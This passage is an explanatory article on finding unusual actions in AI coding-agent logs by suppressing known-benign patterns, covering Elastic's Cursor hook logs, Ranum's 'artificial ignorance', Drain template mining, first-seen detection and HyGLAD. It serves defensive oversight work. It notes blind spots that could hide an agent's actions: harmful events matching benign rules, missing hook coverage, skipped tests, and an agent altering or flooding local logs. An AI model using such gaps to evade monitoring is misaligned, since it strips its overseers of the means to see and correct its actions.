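# Finding unusual actions in AI agent logs by filtering out known-benign patterns

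## Why look for trouble by removing what is normal?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task step by step. It runs a command or opens a file, reads the result and chooses what to do next. Coding agents, which write and test software on a developer's computer, spend most of their steps on routine work like listing folders, reading source files and running tests. Occasionally an agent does something its owner would want to know about, such as deleting data, sending a password to an outside server, or following instructions that a stranger hid in a web page. Whoever is responsible for the agent then needs a way to find the record of that action among many thousands of harmless ones.

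One way comes from system administrators in the 1990s, who had the same problem with mail server and firewall logs. They wrote rules for entries they knew were harmless, discarded the matches, read what was left, and then wrote more rules.

### What an agent's log holds

Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes an agent log in detail. Elastic, which makes search and security software, had given hundreds of developers a coding agent, then realised it had no record of what the agent did on their laptops. The agent in this account, Cursor, has hooks, which are points in its working loop where it starts an outside program and passes it a description of what is happening. Elastic attached a script of about 280 lines to these hooks. The script approves every action and writes one line about it to a file.

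Hooks fire when a conversation begins or ends, before and after a shell command (a text instruction to the operating system), and before and after a call to a Model Context Protocol server (an outside service that gives the agent extra tools). They also fire before the agent reads a file, after it edits one, when a sub-agent starts or finishes, and when the loop stops. Another hook fires when any tool call succeeds, and another when one fails. A single successful shell command can therefore leave three lines in the log, and an analyst has to merge them or choose one before counting anything.

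Each line gives the time, the user, the machine, the model, the session ID, the hook that fired and the tool. Other fields hold the command, the file path or the server, whichever applies, and sometimes the outcome and duration. In Elastic's sample entry, an agent on a laptop named macbook-dev42 is about to run `npm test -- --watch=false`, which runs a project's tests once. The file path and server fields are empty because a shell command has neither.

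Elastic left out file contents, prompts and the model's replies so it could assure its engineers that nobody was reading their code or conversations. As a result, the log shows that an agent opened a file, but not why. Other logs keep more. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and found that agent logs commonly keep the inputs and results of each operation, while fewer record the agent's reasoning or the permissions it held. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has similar hooks, which do pass along the current permission mode.

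No search can find an action that never reached the log. According to Cursor's documentation, its cloud agents sometimes begin with a few read-only turns, during which no hooks run. Elastic's log also omits the actions of a developer who signs in with a personal Cursor account, if the hooks reach that machine only through the company's Cursor subscription.

An *event* is one logged action with its arguments, such as the test command above. A *trace* is the ordered record of all events in one agent run. The session identifier links the events in a trace, but it is sometimes missing. Users reported in *Cursor hooks intermittently emit empty `conversation_id` / `session_id` on tool-execution events* that some tool events arrive with blank identifiers.

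Events that do the same thing often differ in small details. For example, one agent reads `/tmp/run-4817/out.txt` and another reads `/tmp/run-5220/out.txt`. *Normalisation* replaces the varying number with a placeholder, which makes the two events identical. Their shared form is their *pattern*. The security engineer Marcus Ranum did the same with system logs in *Final sct* (2006), where he removed the variable fields from a message to get a template of its format. A *suppression rule* removes events from review because someone has judged their pattern harmless. Events that match no suppression rule are the *remainder*. A *baseline* is a record of past behaviour used to represent what is normal.

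People use rules because there are too many events to review by hand. In the first two months, Elastic collected more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines, or more than 200,000 a day. At one second per event, a person would need about 60 hours to review a single day's log. Much of that time would be spent on file reads, which outnumbered shell commands by roughly four to one.

### Three ways to search a log

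The most obvious approach is to search for signs of known trouble, which security engineers call signatures. In November 1996 Mike Kienenberger, a systems analyst at a supercomputing centre in Alaska, asked an intrusion detection mailing list which phrases other people looked for. His post, *searching logs for key phrases* (Kienenberger, 1996), included his own list: the mail-server commands VRFY and EXPN, which an outsider can use to discover account names, and the fragments "deni" and "fail", which catch refused connections and failed logins.

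Elastic runs the same kind of search on its agents. One of its queries looks for commands that contain "curl", a download tool, together with "| sh" or "| bash", which would immediately run the downloaded text as a program. A signature like this takes little effort to use, and every match comes with a reason for concern. But it finds only what its author wrote down. The query misses an agent that downloads with a different tool, or that saves the file first and runs it in a second command. It also matches a harmless command that pipes a download into `sha256sum`, which computes a checksum, because "| sha256sum" begins with "| sh". Elastic had a similar problem when its search for file names containing "credentials" returned ordinary project and plan files.

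Statistical scoring looks for departures from a baseline. Agents often read `.env` files because programs keep connection settings there, including passwords, so a signature for `.env` reads would fire constantly. Elastic suggests learning the usual rate instead. If a machine normally shows about four such reads a day, then twenty in one hour, on paths outside the project, are worth investigating. Wang and colleagues describe more elaborate detectors of this type, which combine features such as timing, order of actions and data flow, and learn the expected values from earlier runs. Unlike signatures, scoring can catch harm made up of individually ordinary events. It can also detect when something has stopped happening. But it needs history, which a newly deployed agent does not have, and it is weak at detecting a single harmful act that barely changes the totals, such as one `.env` read to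 steal a password, which raises the day's count from four to five.

With removal, the analyst describes the harmless patterns, deletes the events that match them and reads what is left. Nobody has to know in advance what the trouble will look like, so this approach can turn up an attack, a fault or odd agent behaviour that no one had imagined. It also has blind spots. If a suppression rule deletes `.env` reads, the analyst won't see that there were twenty in the bad hour instead of the usual four. If an agent skips the tests its owner told it to run, there is no event to find. And a harmful action that matches a harmless pattern is deleted too.

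### The argument for removing the benign

The next day, Guido van Rooij, who looked after firewall logs at the company Origin, told Kienenberger that scanning for interesting things was generally a bad idea and that he should filter out the uninteresting ones. On 2 December, after another subscriber had objected, van Rooij (1996) explained why in *Re: searching logs for key phrases*, comparing this approach to defensive programming. A careful programmer who has to check input lists the valid strings and rejects everything else. If he forgets a valid string, the program rejects something harmless but stays secure, whereas forgetting a string on a list of forbidden ones could let an attacker in.

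Any list of log patterns will be incomplete, but gaps are easier to notice and fix when the list holds harmless patterns rather than attack signatures. If a harmless pattern is missing, the event shows up in the remainder, where a reader spends a minute on it and adds a rule. A missing attack signature lets the attack go unseen, and since nobody reads the whole log, nobody learns of the gap. Van Rooij admitted that the filters were hard to write, but said that Origin used them to handle about 160 megabytes of firewall logs a day with much success.

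This approach also assumes that harmless behaviour is easier to list than harmful behaviour. Ranum argued this in a 2005 essay, *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, where he called listing known threats "Enumerating Badness". An antivirus program of the time could detect more than 75,000 viruses, and by the industry estimates he cited, between 200 and 700 new threats appeared every month. His own computer had about 30 legitimate programs on it. Keeping track of those programs is less work than keeping track of every virus, and the shorter list also deals with threats that do not exist yet.

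Ranum also named the method "artificial ignorance". He recalled that he began writing a firewall product in 1994, and that the first version of its log analyser looked for known trouble while the second discarded entries he knew to be uninteresting. If he remembered correctly, his practice may well be older than van Rooij's posts, though he gave no date for the second version. In 1997 he published a short guide to the procedure using standard Unix tools.

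The replies to van Rooij in 1996 already contained the main objection. Boyd Johnson called the advice excellent, but noted that if a filter discards every line containing some harmless keyword, an attacker can put that keyword in, say, a sender's address, and the filter will discard the line along with any warning sign in it (Johnson, 1996). Arjan Vos, an auditor at KPMG, added in the same exchange that a perfectly valid string can still break security, depending on how one defines "valid". Vos (1996) called this nitpicking, but it is a real limit. Van Rooij's asymmetry holds for missing rules, but a suppression rule that matches too much fails as silently as a missing signature does.

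Ranum's arithmetic has a weakness too, because he counted programs on a machine whose owner chose them. Quest (2005), arguing with Ranum on another mailing list, gave the example of a company whose business software only a couple of long-departed developers had understood. Such a company cannot list its legitimate traffic, so a product that blocks everything else will break things. Ranum replied that he had never called the approach a silver bullet, only better than the alternative. Quest's example is less damaging to log review than to blocking, because an unlisted event in a log takes time to read but breaks nothing. Routine actions are also hard to list for AI agents, but for a different reason. An agent composes its own commands and may phrase the same step differently tomorrow, so the list is never quite finished. It is also hard to decide what counts as normal for an agent.

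None of the people who raised problems with the method in the 1996 exchange wanted to give it up. Johnson's only remedy was to combine it with keyword search. Kingsford (1996), who managed an intrusion-detection product, proposed writing signatures for known attacks and filtering out normal activity to find attacks nobody had seen before. Ranum later added statistics. To handle very large logs, Ranum (2006) said that he discarded most entries, sent those worth counting to a database, and had a person look at everything else. Removal seems useful for finding unforeseen events, while signature or keyword matching and statistics cover cases that it handles badly.

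### New, rare and harmful

Discussions of unusual behaviour tend not to distinguish between new, rare and harmful events. An event is new if its pattern does not occur in the baseline, rare if its pattern occurs only a few times over a long period, and harmful if it does damage or goes against what the agent's owner would allow. A program can identify new and rare events by counting, but it can't identify harmful ones that way because harm depends on consequences.

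An event can be new, rare or harmful without being either of the other two. Suppose a software team switches to a different testing tool on a Monday morning. The first command that calls the tool is new, since nothing in the baseline resembles it, but by evening the agents have run it four hundred times without harm. Now suppose an agent runs a script every January to update the year in the company's copyright notices. That event is rare, but it is harmless and not new to a baseline that covers a few years. Finally, suppose a badly written set-up file has caused agents, since their first week, to print the database password at the start of every run into a log that the whole company can read. That event has been in the baseline from the start and is as common as any other in it, but it is harmful and somebody needs to stop it.

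The password case is the dangerous one to remove, because an analyst who writes suppression rules for the most frequent patterns would delete it on the first day. Analysts can use frequency to choose which patterns to examine, but they still have to check what each command does before declaring it harmless.

Conversely, many rare entries are harmless, and they fill up what is left after filtering. When Ranum sorted his own laptop's log by frequency for the 1997 guide, *artificial ignorance*, he found about 200 entries at the bottom that looked like transfers of individual picture files, each unique and none of any interest. Agent logs also contain many kinds of activity that each occur rarely. Elastic counted more than 300 different Model Context Protocol servers in use among its staff, and 86% of them had only one or two users each. An alert for rarely used servers would have flagged about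 260 of them.

Someone who reads the remaining events carefully may still be unable to tell whether one is harmful, because that can depend on the agent's task. Wang and colleagues note that some behaviour is anomalous only relative to what the agent was supposed to be doing. Opening a `.env` file is normal for an agent told to start a web application, but hard to explain if the agent was told to correct a spelling mistake on the home page. The two events can look identical in a log like Elastic's, which leaves out the prompts.

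## How does the filtering loop work?

Ranum wrote his guide at the request of other readers of a firewall mailing list. He sent it to the list on 23 September 1997 (Firewall Wizards, 1997). His example is his laptop's system log, which held 3,982 lines.

### Ranum's procedure

The first command strips out details that vary. It deletes the date and time, along with anything else before the laptop's name, "demo", and the process number, which the operating system assigns to each running program. Then it sorts the lines, merges identical ones into a single line with a count, and puts the most frequent at the top. This reduced the 3,982 lines to 889. The most frequent line, with 297 occurrences, recorded a scheduled job that had run as it should.

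Normalisation itself can lose information. Ranum's expression deletes as much of each line as it can, so a line that mentions "demo" a second time, perhaps in a file name, loses everything before the second mention. Parsers that recognise only certain formats can lose even more. In *making sense of logs*, a 2010 article about his work with Ranum, Dilley reported that such parsers ignored new kinds of log line unless they were written with great care. An event that the normaliser cannot parse should go into the remainder unchanged, because it may be a new kind of event.

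Ranum next wrote rules for both ends of the list. The rule for the scheduled job at the top named the exact command. Counting could not merge the picture-file transfers at the bottom, so he wrote a rule that matched any file the transfer program sent, and similar rules for uploads and logins. He saved the rules in a file he called a stop-list and used the search tool `grep` to print only the lines that matched none of them. After merging and counting again, he had 744 distinct lines. Adding a rule for the mail program's delivery records removed 624 of these, leaving 120. There were presumably so many delivery lines because each delivery had its own recipient and message number.

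The next step is to keep adding rules, which Ranum promised would soon make the whole output disappear. But he didn't write one for the second most frequent line, a warning that the mail program's table of alternative addresses was out of date. It appeared 167 times. He rebuilt the table instead, and the warnings stopped. Because he hadn't suppressed them, the log scanner would show the warning the next time the table went stale.

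Some of his rules were also narrower than others. The laptop logged a fixed set of lines about its hardware at startup, and he copied those lines exactly into the stop-list. An ordinary restart then produced no report, but a new disk would. One day he noticed a message in the remainder that the laptop was using wd1a as its main disk, which the filter had let through because his rule named wd0a. He also tested the filter by trying to write to a write-protected floppy disk, and the error messages came through. The file-transfer rules dropped every login and transfer, whoever was at the other end, so they would have hidden a stranger's too.

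Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, distributes a program called logcheck that works similarly and comes with a shared set of rules. Debian's *README.logcheck-database* tells rule writers to match the intended messages "and no more". Its example rule is for a program that reports going online and offline. The rule specifies the computer's name, the program's name and the two permitted messages, and it must match the whole line. Only the timestamp and process number can vary.

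The same document recommends running a new rule as an ordinary search before using it to delete lines. The search prints every line the rule would remove, so the author can check that it catches the intended message and nothing else. A blank line in the rule file acts as an empty expression, which matches every line. Logcheck therefore removes blank lines from its rule files. Ranum's simpler command does not, so a stray blank line in his stop-list could delete the whole log and make it look as though nothing had happened.

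For agent events, the whole procedure looks like this:

```
rules = rules kept from earlier weeks, if any
repeat
    remainder = events that match no rule
    patterns  = group the remainder by normalise(event) and count
    for each pattern, working from both ends of the list:
        read some of its events
        if they show a fault:       fix the cause
        if they look suspicious:    investigate
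        if they are harmless
           and likely to recur:     test a narrow rule, then add it
until another round of rules would cost more than it saves
read the remainder
```

Once the rules work, a computer can apply them continuously. Ranum had written a small program for a commercial firewall that recorded how far into the log it had read, so it could filter just the new lines every few seconds. When the disk failed on another firewall he managed, the filter sent him messages about damaged blocks, even though he had never written a rule to look for disk failures.

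### A week of agent events

Suppose a company's coding agents log 100,000 events in a week. After normalisation, which here keeps the name of each program and of any outside computer it contacts, the events fall into 412 patterns. An analyst reviews the patterns in three rounds and writes one suppression rule for each pattern she judges harmless.

| Round | Patterns suppressed | Events removed | Events removed per rule | Events left | Patterns left |
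|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 91,000 | about 7,600 | 9,000 | 400 |
| 2 | 60 | 8,100 | 135 | 900 | 340 |
| 3 | 200 | 700 | 3.5 | 200 | 140 |

The first 12 rules cover steps that agents take in almost every task, such as listing folders, reading source files and running tests. One of them names a well-known package index, a public server where developers get software libraries, and removes 4,000 downloads in which an agent used curl to fetch libraries from it.

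After round 3, the remainder holds 200 events in 140 patterns. One of those events is the only other curl command of the week, a download from a host that nobody in the company recognises. The analyst can find it by reading the 140 patterns, without thinking to search for curl. In the full log it was one of 100,000 lines, and a search for "curl" would have returned it among 4,001 results. A rule that covered every curl command would have removed it in round 1.

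To find out what the event means, she opens the trace and checks what task the agent had, what it read just before the download and whether it ran the file afterwards. If, for example, a developer had asked for a data set that a university keeps on that host, the event was harmless, and she needs a rule only if the download is likely to happen again.

The first rules remove so much because agents repeat a few steps constantly and do many other things only occasionally. In this example, 3% of the patterns account for 91% of the events. Real logs can be less lopsided. In Ranum's laptop log, the five most frequent lines made up 693 of the 3,982 lines, or about 17%. Part of the difference is due to normalisation. Ranum's command left file names and mail recipients in place, which spread one kind of event over hundreds of different lines.

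A rule for a rare pattern takes as long to write as a rule for a common one, so the benefit per hour of the analyst's work falls quickly. If each rule takes two minutes to test and write, round 1 takes 24 minutes and round 3 takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. Without round 3, she would have 200 more patterns to read, which would take about 33 minutes at ten seconds each. Round 3 therefore saves time only after 12 weeks, and only if all 200 patterns come back every week. She also has to base each rule on just three or four examples, even though it will apply to every later match.

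She could reasonably stop after round 2, read the 340 remaining patterns, and write further rules only for those that recur the following week. When to stop depends on how much time she has and how serious a missed event would be. Ranum's empty output is a risky target while someone is still writing rules, because the quickest way to reach it is to suppress events that nobody has explained. It makes more sense as the result on a quiet day, once the rules are in place. Logcheck, for example, sends no report if every line matches a rule.

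In this first week, the rules save less reading than the table suggests, because normalisation and counting had already reduced 100,000 events to 412 lines, which a person can read in just over an hour. The larger benefit comes in later weeks, when the 272 rules remove familiar patterns so the analyst doesn't have to judge them again. The size of that benefit depends on how many new harmless patterns appear each week.

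### Does the list of harmless patterns end?

Ranum's guide begins by calling the work "a process of constant tuning", in which the administrator adds new uninteresting messages to the filter list as they appear, but ends by calling it a job that takes two hours at most, which the administrator does once and forgets about. In 2006, Ranum made the more modest claim that anyone who sits down and reads the logs will know what the site needs within an hour or two, though that person may still not have a finished list.

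Hicks (2023), in *Trying and Failing to Implement Artificial Ignorance*, gave up on filtering his system's log when his list of boring events grew too long to manage. Over a couple of months, he spent five or six hours going through dumps of the log and writing expressions for entries he did not care about. He had said that the list might be long but "it'll end at some point". It kept growing, even though he had told his programs to log less wherever he could.

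The method failed for Hicks because it took too much work. He had already spent more than twice Ranum's maximum time and was not close to finishing. He did not report that the method had hidden a problem from him, and he still liked the idea. He wondered whether to filter one program at a time, or one day at a time instead of a month of the whole system, and whether to exclude some programs because they logged too much. His post does not mention merging and counting the lines before writing rules. If he skipped that step, he had no easy way to see which few rules would remove the most lines, and he may have spent his hours on the equivalent of round 3. One person's experience with one system cannot show how often this happens.

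Larger collections of logs suggest that the list does not end. As Dilley recounts, Ranum built a parser that replaces the words and numbers in a log line with markers, leaving only the line's general shape. With Abe Singer at the San Diego Supercomputer Center, he ran it on ten years of logs from varied Unix computers and found about 50,000 shapes. That averages nearly 14 new shapes a day, but the total jumped when the centre installed new versions of the operating system. Dilley used the same approach on two years of logs from a large biotechnology company and found fewer than 8,000 shapes.

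The number of rules can differ from these totals. Two unrelated messages with the same number of words can share a shape, and a single message can have several shapes if, for example, some of the file names in it contain spaces. One rule can also cover many shapes. Still, the spikes suggest that the list grows mainly when the software changes.

Debian's shared rules have needed work for the same reason. Debian's *changelog 1.4.7* (2025) lists about fifteen years of changes to logcheck. Logcheck's maintainers were still adding rules in May 2025 and rewriting those for a remote-login program that August. Often a program had only changed the wording or layout of a message. In 2022, for example, they had to update rules because a logging program had introduced a more precise timestamp. After such a change, a narrow rule stops matching and harmless messages return to the remainder, which is annoying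 but safe.

The maintainers sometimes remove rules too. In 2010 they deleted one that had hidden a message about network addresses, because they decided the message probably pointed to a misconfiguration. A list of harmless patterns can therefore be wrong as well as incomplete, so someone has to recheck old rules from time to time. The maintainers lack the time to cover everything, so Debian tells users not to request rules for debugging messages, for software from outside Debian, or for messages that programs produce as they start and stop.

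Some evidence suggests that the work gets lighter. Tenable's *More on "Never Before Seen" Log Events* describes a script that raises an alert the first time a type of event involves a particular computer. Tenable, a security company that employed Ranum in 2006, found that alerts fell steadily as the script built up a history on home, laboratory and several large networks. A large network could still produce many alerts, and one of Tenable's examples had 2,062. Some of those would have been familiar types of event appearing on a computer for the first time, so the figure overstates how many types were new to the network. Tenable was also promoting its own product and gave no rates to show how fast the alerts declined.

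These accounts do not support the idea that the list of harmless patterns is ever complete. New ones probably become less frequent while the software stays the same, then arrive in a burst when it changes. The method remains practical as long as people can judge new patterns faster than they appear. Ranum could do this on one laptop in 1997, but Hicks could not in the hours he was willing to spend. A new model or set of tools may affect coding agents' logs as a new operating system affected the supercomputer logs, because it can change the commands that agents choose for the same work. Automatic rule writing could reduce the labour, but someone would still have to decide what is harmless.

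### Counting what the rules remove

A suppression rule hides how often its pattern occurs, as with the `.env` reads. If the agents in the example download from the package index 40,000 times the following week instead of 4,000, perhaps because one is stuck in a loop, the remainder looks the same.

In 2006, Ranum addressed this problem by telling a subscriber to throw away only what he was sure he did not care about, count what he threw away, and compare the counts from one day to the next. Dilley quotes Ranum as saying, more generally, that the number of times an uninteresting thing happens is interesting.

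Counting the removed events adds little work to the loop. Each rule needs one counter, so the 272 rules in the example produce 272 numbers a day, however many events they remove. Ranum suggested storing the counts in a round-robin database, which holds a fixed amount of history and overwrites the oldest figures with new ones. A program can compare each count with its usual range and report only the exceptions. A person reads those along with the events that no rule removed, and uses what they learn to add a new suppression rule or something else to count.

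The comparison has to allow for ordinary variation. If developers rarely use their agents at weekends, nearly every count will drop on Saturday and rise again on Monday. Comparing each Monday with earlier Mondays avoids most of those false alarms. The cause of a change also can't be identified from the count alone. A sudden rise could come from a stuck agent, a new project, or a rule that has begun to match events its author never saw.

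Some totals are more useful than a count of events. For each outside address in a company's firewall records, Dilley added the bytes that internal computers sent and subtracted the bytes they received. Most internet services send more data into a company than they take out, so the addresses with a large positive total made a short list worth checking. In the hour he shows, the top entry was a classified-advertising site that had received about 13 million bytes more than it sent. He found that the method could expose hidden connections to an attacker's server and unauthorised private networks. An agent log could support the same check if it recorded how much data each command sent and received, which Elastic's sample entry does not.

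### Events that should have happened

The basic loop cannot detect that an expected event is missing. Suppose one of the rules from round 1 removes 6,000 test runs a week. Then someone accidentally deletes the line in the agents' standing instructions that tells them to run the tests. The agents keep changing code but stop testing it. No unusual event appears, and the analyst does not notice the missing test runs because the rule had always removed them before she looked.

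She needs an inverse check, which reports when a routine event fails to occur. Rich Kulawiec recommended one in a message to network operators, which Herbert (2018) quoted in his reply, *improving signal to noise ratio from centralized network syslogs*. Kulawiec had written dozens of small log filters like Ranum's and said the approach worked, but he thought it was also a good idea to make sure that "routine boring things are still happening". Ranum had also said to look for usual events that do not happen.

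The suppression rules are a starting point because each describes something that happens routinely. If the program already counts what each rule removes, it can report any rule whose count falls to zero or far below normal. In the example, it would report the missing test runs within a day.

This works well for common patterns and badly for rare ones. The 200 patterns from round 3 occur 3.5 times a week on average. If events occur independently, a pattern with that average has about a 3% chance of not occurring in a given week. About six of the 200 would be absent each week by chance, and investigating each absence would waste an analyst's time. For a pattern that averages 135 events a week, like those in round 2, a week without any almost certainly means that something has changed.

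Totals also miss small failures. If a single agent skips its tests once, the count drops from 6,000 to 5,999. To detect this, a program has to check within each trace that one event accompanies another. For example, it could report every trace in which an agent submits finished code without an earlier test run. Somebody has to decide beforehand that testing must come before submission, so this kind of check loses the main advantage of removal.

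Some pairs of events are easier to specify because the software creates them. Dilley used one such pair to look for infected computers. When a computer needs a website's address, it sends a query to a name server and normally receives an answer. For each computer, his program added one point for a query and subtracted one for an answer. Healthy computers received at least as many answers as they sent queries, so their scores stayed low. Computers with the Conficker worm sent large numbers of queries that got no answer, so their scores climbed. The program issued a warning if a score passed 1,000 within an hour and a stronger alert at 5,000.

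The same arithmetic works for an agent log that has one line before each shell command and another after it. If a trace has more start lines than end lines, a command may have frozen, somebody may have blocked one, or part of the log may be missing.

A missing line is hard to interpret because, as Bellovin (2007) warned in lecture slides on logging, the absence of entries is not evidence that nothing happened. He noted that attackers often try to alter logs and can also fill a log with harmless junk, then begin the real attack once there is no room left to record it. A coding agent that runs commands under a developer's account may be able to change any log file that account can write to. The slides suggest using a separate log server because a log on the local machine is easy to keep but vulnerable. The inverse check should run on that server too, because a check on the developer's laptop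 could stop at the same time as the log.

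## Can the rules be written automatically?

At two minutes per rule, an analyst needs about nine hours to write the 272 rules in the example week, and more time whenever the agents' software changes. Much of this work is mechanical. She compares similar events, works out which parts vary, and writes an expression that allows for the variation. Software can do that too, but it can't determine which events are harmless. Most automatic methods treat an event as harmless if it, or something like it, has happened before.

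### Template mining

Ranum had to know that times and process numbers vary before he could strip them out. A template miner finds the parts that vary by comparing lines. *Drain* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) describes a miner that reads a log one line at a time, sorts the lines into groups and keeps a template for each, with an asterisk in place of every word that varies.

Suppose an agent log contains these three commands:

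```
1  curl -O https://index.example/alpha.whl
2  curl -O https://index.example/beta.whl
3  curl -O https://unknown.example/setup.sh
```

The first two download libraries from the company's usual package index. The third downloads a script from a host that nobody recognises.

Drain splits line 1 at the spaces into three words. It then looks for existing groups with the same number of words and the same first one or two words, depending on a setting. There are none yet, so it creates a group whose template is exactly line 1.

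Line 2 also has three words and begins the same way, so Drain compares it with that template. The similarity score is the fraction of positions where the words are identical, which here is two out of three, or 0.67. That is above the thresholds of between 0.3 and 0.5 that He and colleagues used, and above the default of 0.4 in *Drain3*, logpai's newer version of the software, so line 2 joins the group. Drain then replaces the differing word with an asterisk, making the template `curl -O *`. Drain treats a word as constant until another line in its group has a different word in the same place.

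Line 3 also scores 0.67 and joins the group. A suppression rule made from `curl -O *` would hide the download from the unknown host, which is the event the analyst found in the example week.

Part of the problem is that Drain treats a whole web address as one word. Drain3 can also split lines at slashes, which makes the host and the file name separate words. Lines 1 and 2 then produce the template `curl -O https: index.example *`. Line 3 matches this template in three of five positions. That score of 0.6 is still above the default threshold, so Drain3 adds the line to the template and replaces the host with an asterisk as well. A threshold of 0.7 would keep line 3 separate, but it would also split up harmless lines that contain several varying words, leaving the analyst with more templates to read.

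Another solution is to stop learning before filtering begins. Drain3 has a match-only mode that compares new lines with its existing templates without changing them, and returns no match if a line does not fit any template exactly. An analyst can mine templates from a baseline, approve the harmless ones, and send everything else to the remainder. With slashes as separators and only lines 1 and 2 in the baseline, line 3 would reach her even at the default threshold. If she leaves learning on, a template she has approved may later match more commands. Drain3 reports each change to a template, so she can at least suspend the rule until she has reviewed it again.

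Drain is fast enough for large logs. Pinjia He and colleagues tested it on five collections of log messages, and it processed the largest, which had about 11 million lines and 29 types of event, in under six minutes. Its accuracy at grouping lines of the same type ranged from 0.84 to 0.99 across the five collections.

A template miner with high accuracy can still make a poor filter, because an error in one important type of event can matter more than many errors elsewhere. When the researchers gave the output of several miners to the same anomaly detector, SHISO, with an accuracy of 0.93, led to 1,907 false alarms, while Drain, with 0.99 on the same log, led to 278.

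None of this shows the analyst which templates are harmless. *MicroRCA-Agent* (2025) describes a system that uses language-model agents to find the causes of software faults. The system uses Drain only to merge repetitive lines and reduce the volume of data. A person still has to approve templates before using them for suppression, though approving a template takes less time than writing one.

### First-seen detection

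In first-seen detection, a program records the values that have occurred in some field, such as the hosts that agents contact. It reports an event only if the value is new, then records that value too. Each recorded value therefore works like an automatically written suppression rule. Tenable's "never before seen" script did this for event types on each computer.

The method suits fields with a limited number of values, such as program names, hosts and outside tools. It works badly on whole commands, since nearly every long one would count as new.

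Someone has to choose how far back the set should reach. In Sumo Logic's security product, the baseline covers the last 90 days by default, which is also the maximum, and a rule needs at least 7 days of data before it can report anything (*Write a First Seen Rule*). Customers used to wait days for the program to gather a baseline, but in *New method for building baselines* (2025), Sumo Logic announced that it would build baselines from stored logs instead, usually within minutes. Another company, Scanner, says it lets customers choose the period, such as the previous 30 days (Help Net Security, *Scanner flags odd logins and API spikes without rescanning weeks of logs*).

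A short baseline misses infrequent routine events. If a harmless job runs once a month, a 7-day baseline has about a one in four chance of including it. Sumo Logic warned in an earlier version of its guide that short learning periods can cause false alarms for this reason. Even a 90-day baseline is too short for the script that updates copyright notices every January, so the script would look new each year.

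A longer baseline is more likely to include something harmful. If agents take a certain harmful action once every 100 days on average, at random times, a 7-day baseline has about a 7% chance of including it and a 90-day baseline about 59%. Sumo Logic's product raises no alert for anything in the baseline. For coding agents, a baseline slightly longer than a month, with a few handwritten rules for yearly jobs, seems a sensible compromise.

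The customer also chooses between one baseline for the whole organisation and a separate one for each user or machine. If all 1,100 machines in Elastic's account started using a new package server, a shared baseline would produce one report and separate baselines would produce 1,100. But a shared baseline would not report an agent that only edits documentation contacting the payroll server if another agent had already done so.

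Recording combinations of values, such as which agent contacted which server, would catch that event. But many harmless combinations are also new, especially when the names of agents or servers change often.

### HyGLAD

*Hypergraph-Guided Regex Filter Synthesis for Event-Based Anomaly Detection* (Ferreira, Nicolet and colleagues, 2025) tries to solve this problem by learning which kinds of user perform which operations. The paper's program, HyGLAD, writes its rules as regular expressions, which are formulas that each describe a set of strings. HyGLAD accepts any event that matches a rule and flags the rest, which makes it the closest of the automatic methods to a suppression list.

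The paper uses an example with four users of a cloud computing service:

| User | Name | Operations besides checking status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AttrService-InstanceRole-BTDN | create, delete |
| 2 | AttrService-DataRole-QRIU | start, stop |
| 3 | ModelService-DataRole-AUIB | start, stop |
| 4 | ModelService-InstanceRole-ZXWI | create, delete |

All four also check the status of the same rented computer. A rule should allow a new user name only for operations that similarly named users already perform. A list of exact names would raise a false alarm as soon as the service created another user with "InstanceRole" in its name. A rule that let any similar name perform any operation would accept a "DataRole" user deleting the computer, which has never happened.

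#### The graph and the similarity measure

HyGLAD first turns the log into a hypergraph, a graph in which an edge can join any number of points instead of only two. Every distinct value in a field becomes a point, and every event becomes an edge that joins its user, operation, computer and other values. The example has 12 events because each of the four users performs three operations.

The program then scores how similar each pair of points is. It adapts an earlier method based on the idea that two things are similar if they connect to similar things. In that method, the scores for all pairs form a table S, which the program calculates in repeated rounds:

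```
S(0)   = I
S(n+1) = I + c · L ∘ N ∘ (Aᵀ S(n) A)
```

The table I gives each point a score of 1 with itself and 0 with every other point. A records which points are connected, and N divides each score by the product of the two points' numbers of connections. L measures how similar the values themselves look, and ∘ multiplies the tables entry by entry. The number c, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes distant connections count for less.

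In a simplified version, each user is connected directly to their three operations, differences between names are ignored, and c is 0.8. Users 1 and 4 share all three operations, so three of the nine possible pairings match, and their first-round score is 0.8 × 3/9, or about 0.27. Users 2 and 4 share only the status check, so they score 0.8 × 1/9, or about 0.09. With a threshold of 0.2, the program would merge users 1 and 4 but not users 2 and 4.

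In the full method, each event becomes a point, and similarity has to pass through the events. But the paper sets L to zero for any two different events. Taken literally, that would stop similarity from passing between users, so the working program presumably treats events differently.

L is zero for two ordinary values that come from different fields or have different types. Otherwise it depends on how far apart the two strings are. Once HyGLAD has replaced some values with expressions, it compares two expressions by sampling strings that each one matches. The distance between them is the largest gap between a sampled string from either expression and the nearest sampled string from the other.

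#### Writing the expressions

When two points score above the threshold, HyGLAD looks for an expression that covers both values and excludes certain others. To find the values it must exclude, it looks for events that are identical except in that one field. Users 2 and 3 also check the computer's status, so an expression for users 1 and 4 must not match their names. The paper prints the two resulting expressions the wrong way round and with lengths that do not fit its own examples. Corrected, they are:

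```
create, delete, check status:  [A-Za-z]{4,5}Service-InstanceRole-[A-Z]{4}
start, stop, check status:     [A-Za-z]{4,5}Service-DataRole-[A-Z]{4}
```

The first expression matches four or five letters, then "Service-InstanceRole-", then four capital letters. The 12 original events are now six rules, one for each combination of expression and operation.

This safeguard works only if some event by user 2 or 3 matches one by user 1 or 4 in everything but the name. If users 2 and 3 had never checked the computer's status, there would be no such match. By the paper's definition, HyGLAD would then have no names to exclude and could write an expression that covers all four users.

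The remaining protection is a penalty that HyGLAD uses to choose between expressions. The penalty is higher for long expressions, which are slow and hard to read, and for expressions that match many strings. For the identifiers i-12345, i-12739 and i-12119, an exact list matches 3 strings, "i-12" followed by any three digits matches 1,000, and "i-" followed by any five digits matches 100,000. HyGLAD keeps merging points this way until no more merges are possible.

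#### How well it did

Ferreira and colleagues tested HyGLAD on five datasets. Falcon, Flask and Live are new collections from a web application platform, a music catalogue and a cricket score service. For these three, they trained on a week to a month of normal events and tested on ten other days that included anomalies. The Out dataset comes from an incident in which customers of a cloud provider could not log in for two hours, and BETH is an existing cybersecurity dataset.

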